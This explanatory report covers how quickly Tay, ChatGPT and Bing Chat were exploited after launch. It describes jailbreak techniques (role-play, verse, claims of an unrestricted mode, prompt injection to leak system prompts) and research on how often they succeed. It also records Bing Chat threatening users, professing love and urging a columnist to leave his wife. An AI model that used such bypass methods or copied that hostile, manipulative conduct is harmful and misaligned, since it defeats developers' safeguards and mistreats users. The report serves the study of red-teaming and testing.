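# How quickly public chatbots are exploited after launch, and what testing could have caught

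## What counts as a launch, an exploit and a widely shared one

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones today (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude) run on large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and write replies a word or part of a word at a time. Their developers want them to answer almost anything but refuse a few things, such as help with weapons or requests for racial abuse. After most major releases, somebody outside the company has publicly shown a way around those refusals, often within hours or days. The time this takes can be measured, and it bears on whether the developer's own testing could have found the weakness first, which is harder to determine. But news stories, company statements and social media posts tend to use different start and end points, so the same episode can seem to have taken minutes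 or days.

### How developers restrain a chatbot

Most of the restraint comes from training. After its first round of training, a language model will continue nearly any text, including text its developer would not want published. The developer therefore trains it further, usually in the sequence described in the taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. People first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second program learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers that this program scores highly. The process gives the model a strong tendency to refuse certain requests, but nothing in the software enforces refusal.

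After a model is trained, the developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before the user's first message. For example, a developer might write that the model is a financial assistant and should be concise. The model receives these instructions and the user's words as one stream of text, so a user can write something that overrides the instructions. This is called prompt injection, and NIST likens it to the flaw behind decades of attacks on databases, in which a program treats typed-in data as a command.

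Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. NIST warns that classifiers may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard, though the hope is that the layers fail on different ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, developers are adopting this "defence-in-depth" so that one broken safeguard does less damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* illustrates the idea with the usual picture of Swiss cheese slices in a row, where an attack succeeds only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

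### Three kinds of exploit

An exploit is any use that makes a chatbot do what its developer meant to prevent. Public reports mostly concern three kinds.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers that its developer used training or filters to block. For example, a bookshop might train its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and a customer might get the ending by asking the chatbot to play a character who loves spoiling books. NIST sorts hand-made jailbreaks into two families. The first, which includes the bookshop example, creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The second puts the request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover, such as a code or a less common language.

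A system-prompt leak occurs when a chatbot reveals its standing instructions to a user against the developer's wishes. If the bookshop had told its chatbot to recommend slow-selling cookbooks first, and a customer got it to print that instruction, that would be a leak. Leaks can be easy to produce. NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the hidden prompts for certain models and collections of prompts.

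The remaining kind is an elicited offensive output, where a user gets the chatbot to produce text that embarrasses its maker. In a harmless example, a visitor might coax a football club's chatbot into insulting the club's mascot. This may take a jailbreak or hardly any technique.

These exploits vary widely in difficulty. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models by attacking them, is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unblock a wide range of forbidden requests, rather than narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one kind. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) distinguishes a repeatable method for getting harmful and accurate information from a single toxic remark. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes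 the gap to companies concentrating their money and effort on a narrow set of dangerous requests. This also explains why a model can do well in the developer's published tests while people on social media are already sharing its toxic replies. The time to a first exploit therefore means little unless the reader also knows what the exploit unlocked.

### What happens before a launch

Pre-launch testing means every check made before the public gets access. In NIST's outline, developers run evaluations before training to try to predict how the model will turn out, then evaluate intermediate versions during training. After training, they measure what the finished model can do and separately test how well its safeguards hold.

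Much of this work is automatic. The developer can run standard collections of forbidden requests and count how many get through. It can also have one model generate and refine attacks on another while a third checks whether they worked. Red-teaming in the older sense uses human attackers. NIST defines it as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in a system, including unforeseen behaviour.

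The testers are the developer's own staff, outside specialists and sometimes governments. Davies says his team has worked with most of the leading laboratories over two years, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to find and report attacks and help fix them. Some developers pay bounties to outsiders who report a flaw. Others release the product to a limited group of users first. This tests it under conditions closer to ordinary use, but a limited group will enter far fewer strange prompts than the whole public.

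NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources "or luck" will find, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test. New attacks appear, and models change after the test. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Davies reports that his team has broken every model it has tested. An exploit after launch is therefore weak evidence that nobody tested the model, and it is more informative to look at what the exploit was and how hard it was to find.

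### Four dates and one rule

Accounts of an exploit tend to run together four dates.

- The first success is the moment somebody first gets the chatbot to misbehave. It usually happens in a private window, and often nobody can date it afterwards.
- The first public post is the moment somebody shows the result to strangers. It normally carries a timestamp.
- The first established coverage is the first story in a news outlet with editors and a reputation to lose. It can trail the post by hours or weeks.
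- The developer's confirmation is the company's own acknowledgement, which may come late, in vague terms, or never.

The interval in every case runs from launch to the first public post of an exploit that was later widely shared. "Widely shared" means that people well beyond the finder's own circle saw it, as shown by heavy reposting or coverage in an established outlet. If the original post is gone or has no reliable timestamp, the date of the first coverage in an established outlet is used as the latest possible date for the post. If an exploit went unnoticed at first and spread later, the date it was posted and the date it began to spread are both given.

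It only becomes clear in hindsight which post mattered, and someone else may have found the same exploit earlier without sharing it. The interval is therefore an upper limit on the time to first success. It is also biased towards exploits that people enjoy sharing, which matters when comparing cases.

The start of the interval is as hard to define as the end. In principle, launch is the moment when people outside the developer and its chosen testers can first use a system. In practice, companies release systems in stages. Paying customers may get a model before everyone else, one country before another, or people on a waiting list before the general public. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, had a limited preview well before its general release. Counting from general release would make an exploit found during the preview appear to predate the launch.

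A limited preview gets its own launch date, and an exploit found during it counts from the day the preview opened. A new model counts as a new launch even under an old name, and so does a major new feature such as image generation. Smaller updates are harder to classify because a developer can change a system prompt without telling anyone, so the exploited chatbot may differ slightly from the one that launched. If an exploit depended on such a change, the report gives both the time since the change and the time since launch.

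The reported time from launch to exploit should be only as precise as the evidence. When sources give only calendar days, "the next day" can mean anything from a few minutes to almost 48 hours later. Clock times without a time zone are nearly as imprecise.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's Tay is an unusually well-documented example. Tay was a chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. By the next day it had become notorious for racist, sexist and antisemitic posts, and Microsoft had taken it offline.

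Tay ran for a little under sixteen hours, if eWeek's time for its last tweet, just after midnight on 24 March, is New York time. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) puts the first tweet at 1:14 pm. Neither outlet gives a time zone, and if both used the same one, Tay lasted about eleven hours. But TechCabal covers African technology from Lagos, where 1:14 pm is 12:14 UTC, or 8:14 am in New York. Twitter built the time of posting into each tweet's identification number, and the number in TechCabal's link also gives 12:14 UTC. The longer estimate fits the 16 hours in New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) and in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*. Over that time Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets, about a hundred a minute.

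Microsoft's own account is less precise but consistent with this. A company representative said that Microsoft had noticed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay "within the first 24 hours of coming online", according to a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post as *Microsoft’s AI Twitter bot gets yanked offline after spouting racist, sexist tweets*. Tay was shut down early on Thursday, according to the same report.

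The end point is harder to fix to the hour. Tay replied in public, so a successful provocation was public as soon as it happened. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, dates the offensive messages to Wednesday, the day of the launch, and a reporter for MIT Technology Review got a crude reply that day without much provocation. The interval was therefore under sixteen hours, possibly well under. Ingram's article for *Fortune* appeared at 11:07 am New York time on Thursday, nearly 27 hours after launch. It quotes a statement Microsoft had sent to *Business Insider*, so at least one other outlet was already asking questions. The BBC's *Tay* reports that the formal apology came on Friday, so using the apology as the end point would give an interval of two days instead of less than one.

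People still dispute what went wrong with Tay. The popular explanation is that users taught it to be racist. Walker (2016) gave that explanation but also blamed a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which people used to dictate the worst things they could think of. The security blog post *Repeat After Me* attributes almost all the objectionable tweets to dictation, based on tens of thousands of tweets that its author went through. The author published only a small, non-random sample, so "almost all" rests largely on one person's reading. *The Verge*, which the post quotes, also searched the tweets and attributed "many" to dictation.

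Users certainly did not dictate all of Tay's replies. New America records that Tay denied the Holocaust in answer to a direct question. But such a reply is weak evidence that users had taught Tay anything that day, because it could have come from the public data Microsoft used to build the bot, so there is less evidence that Tay was rapidly corrupted by learning from users than the well-known story suggests.

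As a precaution, Microsoft had given Tay prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company described a good deal of filtering and admitted a "critical oversight" for this attack. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, thought the problem went beyond this oversight. They argued that developers have an extra duty of care when their software changes itself in response to the general public.

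Unlike the chatbots that came after it, Tay was designed to keep learning from its conversations, so one group's abuse could in principle change what everyone else saw. Developers of later chatbots serve the same trained model to everyone until they update it. A user can steer the replies within a conversation, but this doesn't change the model for the next person. Users can still share screenshots and techniques, and others can check a technique by trying it themselves. Most later chatbots also answer in private, so the first successful exploit and the first public post about it are separate events, whereas for Tay they were the same tweet. Usually only the person who found the exploit knows how much time passed between the two.

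## ChatGPT was jailbroken on its release day

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. By the end of that day, users had posted several ways around its refusals. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

The best record of that day is *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compiled largely from screenshots on Twitter. He wrote that users broke the safeguards almost immediately, but he gave no clock times. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), users in Japan crashed the site "only hours after launch" while OpenAI's researchers slept. OpenAI therefore probably launched during the day in California, and users probably broke the safeguards within hours. The exact time is known for one related tweet, in which Riley Goodside, an engineer known for experimenting with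 prompts, discussed ChatGPT's web-browsing setting, a line in its system prompt. As with Tay, the number in the tweet's link gives the time of posting, 09:51 UTC on 1 December, or 1:51 am in San Francisco.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 30 November and links to eleven reports in its entry *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*. Bloomberg, The Intercept, The Daily Beast and The Times ran stories about the exploits before the end of the year.

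### An added layer of indirection

Most of the attacks in Mowshowitz's collection needed no technical skill. Users asked ChatGPT to play a role, or to write a scene in which a character explained the forbidden material. Others asked for the material as a poem or in a comically cute voice. Some told the chatbot that it was in a special mode where the usual rules didn't apply, or that researchers needed examples of bad answers to make models safer. One user got ChatGPT to suggest more ways to jailbreak it. Some attempts failed, including one by a user who asked for details to make a novel accurate.

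One reader observed that all these attacks are indirect. The user asks for something permitted, such as a play, that contains the forbidden information. In NIST's terms, role-play mostly exploits a conflict in the model's training, while verse and odd voices exploit gaps in that training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, suggested why such jailbreaks might work. A language model learns an ability from a huge amount of text, and the ability depends on many parts of the network. Later training against misuse may add only a small patch that responds to the usual way of asking. A request for a poem on the same subject might not trigger the patch, so the model could still use the ability. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody could look inside the network to check this.

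Poetry could still be used to jailbreak chatbots three years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Italy's Icaro Lab wrote harmful requests as poems and got past the safeguards of 25 models 62 per cent of the time, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025).

*A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) reported that by 4 December people were calling these workarounds "jailbreaking". Willison, a programmer, had turned it into a game in which the player asks ChatGPT directly for ideas for crimes, gets a refusal, and then has to get it to answer anyway. Asking directly makes the game harder because the refusal stays in the conversation and influences later replies. Willison distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection because ChatGPT's refusals came from training, and his intuition was that nobody could fix the workarounds.

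### What still worked on 5 December

Five days after launch, a blogger collected the known methods and tried them again, mostly with the same question, how to start a car without its key. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) gives these results:

| Type of attack | Result on 5 December |
|---|---|
| Claiming that the chatbot has an unrestricted mode | A short version that had worked the day before failed, but a longer one still worked |
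| Asking for the answer as verse, dialogue or code | Worked, but not every time |
| Reminding the chatbot, after a refusal, of the task it was doing | Worked |
| Asking for the hidden instructions by prompt injection | Worked in five of six attempts |
| Telling the chatbot to ignore its content filter | Worked only after repeated reminders |
| Making a deliberate error for the chatbot to correct | Made no clear difference |

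At most two methods had stopped working, and one of those worked again with more elaborate wording. OpenAI may have fixed even less than this suggests. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same prompt, as the company warned at launch, so one failed attempt doesn't prove that a method had been blocked. But Mowshowitz had already seen signs of extra safeguards, and another user found that several prompts copied word for word no longer worked after a few days.

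The blogger asked for the hidden system prompt in two ways and got identical text, which suggests that ChatGPT was copying it rather than making it up. The text also contained the correct date, which the model could hardly have produced unless OpenAI had supplied it, because its training data ended in September 2021. The leak did little damage. When users then told ChatGPT that its browsing was switched on, it still had no internet access and invented the web pages they asked for.

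### What OpenAI had said and tested

OpenAI (2022) warned in its launch post that ChatGPT "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and that the separate filter for warning about or blocking unsafe content would miss some cases and wrongly flag others. Users could report bad answers through the interface, and a contest offered up to $500 in credits for feedback. But the company was particularly interested in harm that might occur when nobody was trying to cause it. The post didn't mention role-play or any other method of attack, or how often such attacks succeeded.

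The testing was hurried because OpenAI decided late to launch. It had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised products and reversed that decision in November, according to a *Forbes* story quoted by Willison (2025). John Schulman, a co-founder, chose the launch date about two weeks beforehand. Christina Kim, who worked on the model, told The Verge that the team had built much of the system by then but had not tested its security, so they spent much of the remaining time on red-teaming. About 50 friends and relatives had also been using a prototype, which counts as testing rather than a launch because OpenAI had chosen them.

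In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four of the people who built ChatGPT described how they prepared for its release. Jan Leike, who led work on making the models do what users want, said that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model, and that outside groups did the same. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the only unwanted outputs the tests found were ones that GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, also produced. Because GPT-3.5 was already available to software developers, the team didn't regard ChatGPT as a new risk. Schulman was most worried that ChatGPT would make things up. It did better than earlier models on what he called "limited evaluations", and the company released it.

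"Everybody" may be an exaggeration. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Both claims could be true, since people can test a model without knowing its release date. None of these accounts gives the number of attacks tried or the share that succeeded, and all date from after ChatGPT had become famous.

### Was OpenAI surprised?

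In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, Yudkowsky argued that OpenAI probably believed it was trying hard but had nobody on its team who was really creative about breaking things, let alone "as creative as the combined internet".

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback who had earlier worked at OpenAI, thought this was a serious misreading of the company. The attacks weren't hard to find, and the launch post had said that harmful requests would sometimes succeed. He guessed that OpenAI understood these failures well before release and had no good way to fix them. Twitter users had probably found funnier attacks than OpenAI had, and perhaps more reliable ones, but he considered that very different from OpenAI thinking that no attack existed.

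Christiano also thought it reasonable to release a model with weak protections, because the forbidden information was easy to find with a search engine and a user who has to work to get an offensive reply can't reasonably blame the company for it. He thought a public failure would also encourage other researchers and competitors to work on the problem. He was less convinced that OpenAI needed the public to discover these weaknesses, and suspected that people overstated this need to justify shipping faster.

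If Yudkowsky was right, OpenAI's internal notes from November 2022 would omit the release-day attacks or understate how common and severe they turned out to be, and a few inventive testers could have taught the company a lot. If Christiano was right, the notes would already list the main types of attack. More testers would have found more examples but no remedy, and the same types would keep working long after OpenAI had seen them in public.

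Yudkowsky later said that much of his impression came from ChatGPT's tendency to flatly deny abilities it turned out to have. He had assumed OpenAI trained in those denials and believed them. Christiano guessed instead that the model had generalised from a few human-written examples, and that the people rating its answers had perhaps encouraged the denials. Leike's account fits Christiano's guess better. He told Heaven that the stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged because raters ranked it highly, and that nobody had put it in deliberately. By then Yudkowsky had moved towards the same view of the denials.

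Leike also said that OpenAI had known before the release that jailbreaking was possible, and Agarwal said it wasn't something the company had "completely missed". Both said this afterwards and had a reason to say it. The claims are also fairly weak, because a company can know that jailbreaks exist and still be surprised that strangers find half a dozen on the first day.

### Anthropic's 324 testers

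Another participant in the discussion cited *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study by the rival developer Anthropic. Anthropic paid 324 American crowd workers to try to make a chatbot behave badly. The workers held short conversations, usually of one to four turns, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two replies. At the end of each conversation, they rated the attack from 0 to 4. The project collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, which had either no special safety measures or one of three kinds. Models trained on human feedback, as ChatGPT was, became harder to attack as they grew larger.

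The participant read the published attacks and found that even the best ones against Anthropic's strongest model of this kind were mild compared with what people were getting from ChatGPT. Unless Anthropic was much better at making harmless chatbots, the workers must have missed a lot. The participant took this as some evidence that internal testing can't easily match what internet users find in a day.

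But Ganguli and colleagues also reported that Anthropic staff, testing informally, had found successful types of attack that were absent from the published data. One was role-play, in which they asked the model to act as a malevolent character and it did so. A reply in the discussion instead took this passage as evidence that internal testing was good enough to find role-play attacks, since a few employees had found them without a formal programme, and that OpenAI had probably found them too.

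The details of the study support the reply. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Anthropic paid most of them per set of five conversations, and some reused a template, changing a word or two each time. Only about 7,900 of the attacks were aimed at models trained on human feedback, and the workers didn't know which model they were talking to. Nobody tried to get harmful code, although the models had learned to program. So the study is poor evidence about what a motivated group could find, whatever advantage millions of users have over a few hundred testers.

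The study, published by a competitor of OpenAI, came out in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT, so anyone at OpenAI who read it could have learned about role-play attacks. Willison wrote about prompt injection against an earlier OpenAI model that same month. OpenAI therefore very likely knew about the main types of attack, though Yudkowsky may still have been right that the company underestimated how easily they would work.

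### How a developer could prove what it knew

Yudkowsky proposed a way to settle such arguments in future. A developer could simply announce that it knew of some attacks and expected the public to find them, but outsiders would have to take its word. It would be more convincing to publish hashes of the attacks. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find a second text that produces it. The procedure would go roughly like this:

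1. Before launch, the developer writes a text *m* that describes one known attack and the worst result it produced. For the bookshop chatbot, this might be "asking it to play a character who loves spoilers reveals the ending".
2. The developer adds a long random string *r* and publishes the hash *c* = H(*m*, *r*). Yudkowsky didn't mention the random string, but without it outsiders could guess likely attacks, hash each guess and look for a match.
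3. The developer launches the chatbot, and the public attacks it.
4. Once somebody has posted the same attack, the developer releases *m* and *r*. Anyone can then compute the hash and check that it equals *c*.

A match would prove that the developer had that exact description when it published the hash, and outsiders could test whether the attack worked on the chatbot. The match wouldn't prove that the developer had tried to fix the problem or that it knew of nothing worse. A developer could also cheat by publishing hundreds of hashes and revealing only those that turned out well. Yudkowsky's version limits this by committing the developer to its top four attacks, so people would notice if one stayed secret. He also wanted companies to write down how bad they expected the public's discoveries to be, precisely enough for a milder outcome to count as a pleasant surprise.

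If OpenAI had published four hashes on 30 November 2022, including one for role-play, they would have largely settled the argument with Christiano. Its launch post contained none, and no major developer is known to have published any for a later chatbot.

### The following year

Christiano's reading also implied that the attacks would continue after they were discovered. OpenAI did try to stop them. Within three months, according to Heaven, it was having one chatbot attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Agarwal said the company also added jailbreaks it found in use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report on ChatGPT's next major model, says that data from earlier use reduced the number of jailbreaks that worked.

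Meanwhile jailbreaking became an organised hobby, which some enthusiasts likened to a video game (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*). For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks had also grown elaborate, averaging 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt.

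The team then tested the jailbreaks on six models with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. Five prompts succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. Some of the restricted areas are fairly mild, and the highest success rates across the six models were for political lobbying and legal opinions, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't necessarily apply to weapons advice. Adding an outside check, the filter that OpenAI had mentioned at ChatGPT's launch, cut the success rate by only about nine percentage points.

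A version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023 resisted the jailbreaks much better. About 71 per cent of them now worked less than a tenth of the time, and Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The most effective prompts still succeeded 48 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed 5 per cent of the words in those prompts, the success rate rose to 78 per cent, and when they changed 10 per cent, it rose to 86 per cent. Nearly a year after launch, users could still get the best jailbreaks working again with light rewording, much as the blogger had with a longer prompt on 5 December 2022.

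## Bing Chat gave up its codename within a day

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a chatbot called Bing Chat. The chatbot ran on a newer OpenAI model and could search the web. By the next day a student had extracted its system prompt, which contained its codename, Sydney, and an instruction to keep that name secret. Over the following week, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love. The leak and the hostile replies had different causes and took different lengths of time to emerge, and Microsoft had different warnings of each, though people often tell them as one story about a chatbot out of control.

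Both intervals start on 7 February, when Microsoft (2023) announced that the new Bing was "available in preview now". People had to sign up, and the company planned to extend it to millions of users in the coming weeks, according to Fortune (2023). These early users were closer to the general public than to a group of testers. Microsoft called them "a select set of people" a week later in *The new Bing & Edge*, but they lived in more than 169 countries, and the company thanked them in the same post for blogging about their experience.

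| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft begins testing a chat feature called Sydney in India |
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains on a Microsoft forum that Sydney is insulting |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens the Bing preview |
| 8 February | Kevin Liu extracts the system prompt |
| 9 February | Liu's Twitter post bears this date; Marvin von Hagen gets the same text another way |
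| 10 February | The press reports the leak; Liu's original wording no longer works |
| 14 February | Microsoft confirms that the leaked text is genuine |
| 15 February | Microsoft publishes its account of the first week |
| 16 February | *The New York Times* publishes Kevin Roose's conversation |
| 20 February | The complaint from India begins to spread |
| By 21 February | Microsoft limits the length of conversations |

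### Asking for the text above the conversation

Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, got the system prompt on Wednesday 8 February, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). His Twitter post is dated 9 February. Both dates can be right, because after 4 pm on Wednesday in California it was already Thursday in UTC. If Liu posted that evening, he did so a little over a day after launch; at most, it was about two and a half days after.

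Liu's method worked because of how Bing Chat assembled its input. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the software sent the model each user message together with the recent conversation, the top search results and the system prompt. These formed a single stream of text. Liu told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and write out what was at the beginning of the document above. His screen showed nothing above his message, but the model's input included the system prompt there, so copying it out was a natural way to continue.

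According to Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney* (2023), the chatbot said it couldn't ignore its previous instructions, then quoted the first of them, including its codename. The request to quote the instructions may therefore have mattered more than the order to ignore them.

One leaked rule was that Sydney does not disclose the alias "Sydney". Another, which Willison (2023) posted on 9 February, was that the chatbot should refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". A user can override a rule like this as easily as any other instruction, and Bing's filters evidently didn't block the leaked lines. If the bookshop from the first section ended its chatbot's instructions with a warning not to show them to customers, a customer who got the chatbot to copy them out would get the warning too.

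On Thursday von Hagen, another student, posed as an OpenAI developer and got the same list of rules. As with ChatGPT's system prompt, the match suggested that the chatbot hadn't made the text up. But in *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, AI researcher Evan Hubinger's thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that parts of the longer leaks had to be fake because they mentioned abilities the chatbot couldn't have. Another commenter had reproduced the text many times and noticed that it changed when Microsoft updated Bing, as a real system prompt would.

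Microsoft spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston confirmed to The Verge on 14 February that Liu's text was genuine and "part of an evolving list of controls". The text was probably incomplete, though. According to the LessWrong thread, a Microsoft manager said the leaked versions lacked the sample conversations in the real prompt. A user later extracted one of these conversations by getting the chatbot to print it in encoded form.

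The leak did little harm. There were some 30 rules besides those about secrecy, and The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* (2023) lists several, such as giving informative answers, not breaking copyright and not joking about politicians. Some developers don't try to stop such leaks, and Anthropic doesn't think they need to be prevented. But Microsoft had written two rules against this one, so it was an exploit by Microsoft's own standard.

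### Five months' notice of the technique

Liu's technique, prompt injection, was already known. Riley Goodside had demonstrated it on OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2022, and Willison had named it. According to The Decoder, the blogger Shawn Wang then used it to expose the prompts behind Notion AI, a writing assistant. ChatGPT's system prompt had leaked the same way in December.

Microsoft reacted quickly once the leak was public, and by Friday 10 February Liu's original wording no longer worked. He told Ars Technica that he would be very surprised if the company had done more than slightly adjust a filter, and then he got the prompt again by a different method.

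The company also launched the chatbot knowing that the old name was still in the system and might come out. On the day of Liu's extraction, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Sydney was an early prototype that Microsoft had tried in India and other smaller markets. He said there hadn't been enough time to erase the name from the system before the launch, but the references would soon disappear. (A reader posted this passage of the AP's story under a newsletter by the AI researcher Gary Marcus.)

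It is less clear what Microsoft knew about the system prompt as a whole. The two secrecy rules show that somebody there expected users to ask for it. Microsoft says experts red-teamed Bing's new features over many rounds before the preview, and it lists jailbreaks among the harms it measured. It gives no success rates and doesn't mention leaks of the system prompt. Either the testers tried the September technique and Microsoft launched knowing that it worked, or they didn't try the best-known attack on this kind of product.

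The first explanation seems more likely, because Microsoft had worked with the underlying model for months and Roulston didn't treat the leak as an emergency in the statement. But the evidence is thin, and an oversight in a hurried launch is quite possible. Either way, one tester who had read about prompt injection could have found this weakness in minutes, without a large public release.

### The hostile replies took longer to surface

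The first sign of the other failure came in the launch week, when Neowin's headline about Liu's leak mentioned the chatbot "getting mad". The article probably appeared three to five days after launch, since it cites Ars Technica's story of Friday 10 February and refers to Liu's post as that week's news.

More examples followed in the week of 13 February. Stratechery recounts a widely shared one in which Bing Chat insisted that it was still 2022 and that the second *Avatar* film hadn't come out. Von Hagen posted a conversation in which the chatbot had found his tweets about its rules and called him a potential threat. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #1* that this exchange arguably started the whole affair. It also connects the two failures, because Bing Chat could search the web, so news of the leak could become part of the text it was responding to.

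The best-known case came nine days after launch. On Thursday 16 February, Roose, a technology columnist, published the transcript of a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife, according to Fortune (2023). His column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, also quotes replies about wanting to be free of the Bing team and about hacking into computers. Roose pointed out that the chatbot could only talk about doing these things.

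The interval for the hostile replies was therefore about three to five days if Neowin's headline counts, and at most nine if it doesn't. It's debatable whether all of these cases were exploits. Roose kept asking questions after the conversation had turned strange, whereas the *Avatar* user had only disagreed with the chatbot about a date. But in each case Microsoft hadn't intended such replies, and users needed little or no technique to get them.

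Microsoft had published its own explanation the evening before Roose's column appeared (AllSides' *Microsoft Defends New Bing, Says AI Chatbot Upgrade Is Work in Progress* (2023) dates the post to late Wednesday). Microsoft reported that users had given 71 per cent of the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or depart from its "designed tone". It said this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't run into it.

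An article in the AI Incident Database illustrates the second reason by comparing Roose's conversation to improvised theatre. Improvisers accept their partner's premise and build on it, and a chatbot similarly extends the text it has received with whatever is most likely to come next. Once a conversation contains several emotional replies, another is likely to follow. As the conversation grows, Microsoft's instructions also make up a smaller share of the text the model is working from.

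Microsoft's remedy fits this explanation. It limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and later raised both limits slightly, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. A turn is one question and its reply, so the session limit ended conversations at a third of the length at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. The limits were in place by 21 February, when Ribas mentioned them in a blog post. The chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. The limits restrained the behaviour but didn't change whatever in the model produced it, and they made the chatbot less useful to everybody else.

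Some people thought training was the main cause. A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, and that Microsoft had trained it on sample dialogues without the human-feedback stage used for ChatGPT. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4, and the commenter wrote that the lack of human-feedback training had been confirmed too. The commenter also quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft in early 2023 about rushing to integrate the model without more training. According to the commenter, the warning was specifically about inaccurate or bizarre responses.

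### The trial in India and Indonesia

The most specific early warning appeared on one of Microsoft's own support forums on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, when a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it unfavourably with Sophia, a humanoid robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. A customer service representative responded by asking whether the complaint was related to Bing.

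A second user, who claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, joined Gupta in the thread with similar replies, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic. But a hoaxer in November would have had to guess both the codename and a style of argument that most people first saw in February. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, though an archived copy remains (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*).

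Gupta's complaint attracted no wider attention for 89 days. Then, on Monday 20 February, Ben Schmidt, an information designer, pointed it out on Mastodon and Willison linked to it. If the Indian trial was open to ordinary users, it was arguably a launch itself, with an exploit that was public for almost three months before word of it spread.

Microsoft said Sydney had been an older product. Roulston described it as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, and said the lessons had informed the new Bing. A spokesperson gave Al-Sibai a vaguer date, "more than a year ago", in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*.

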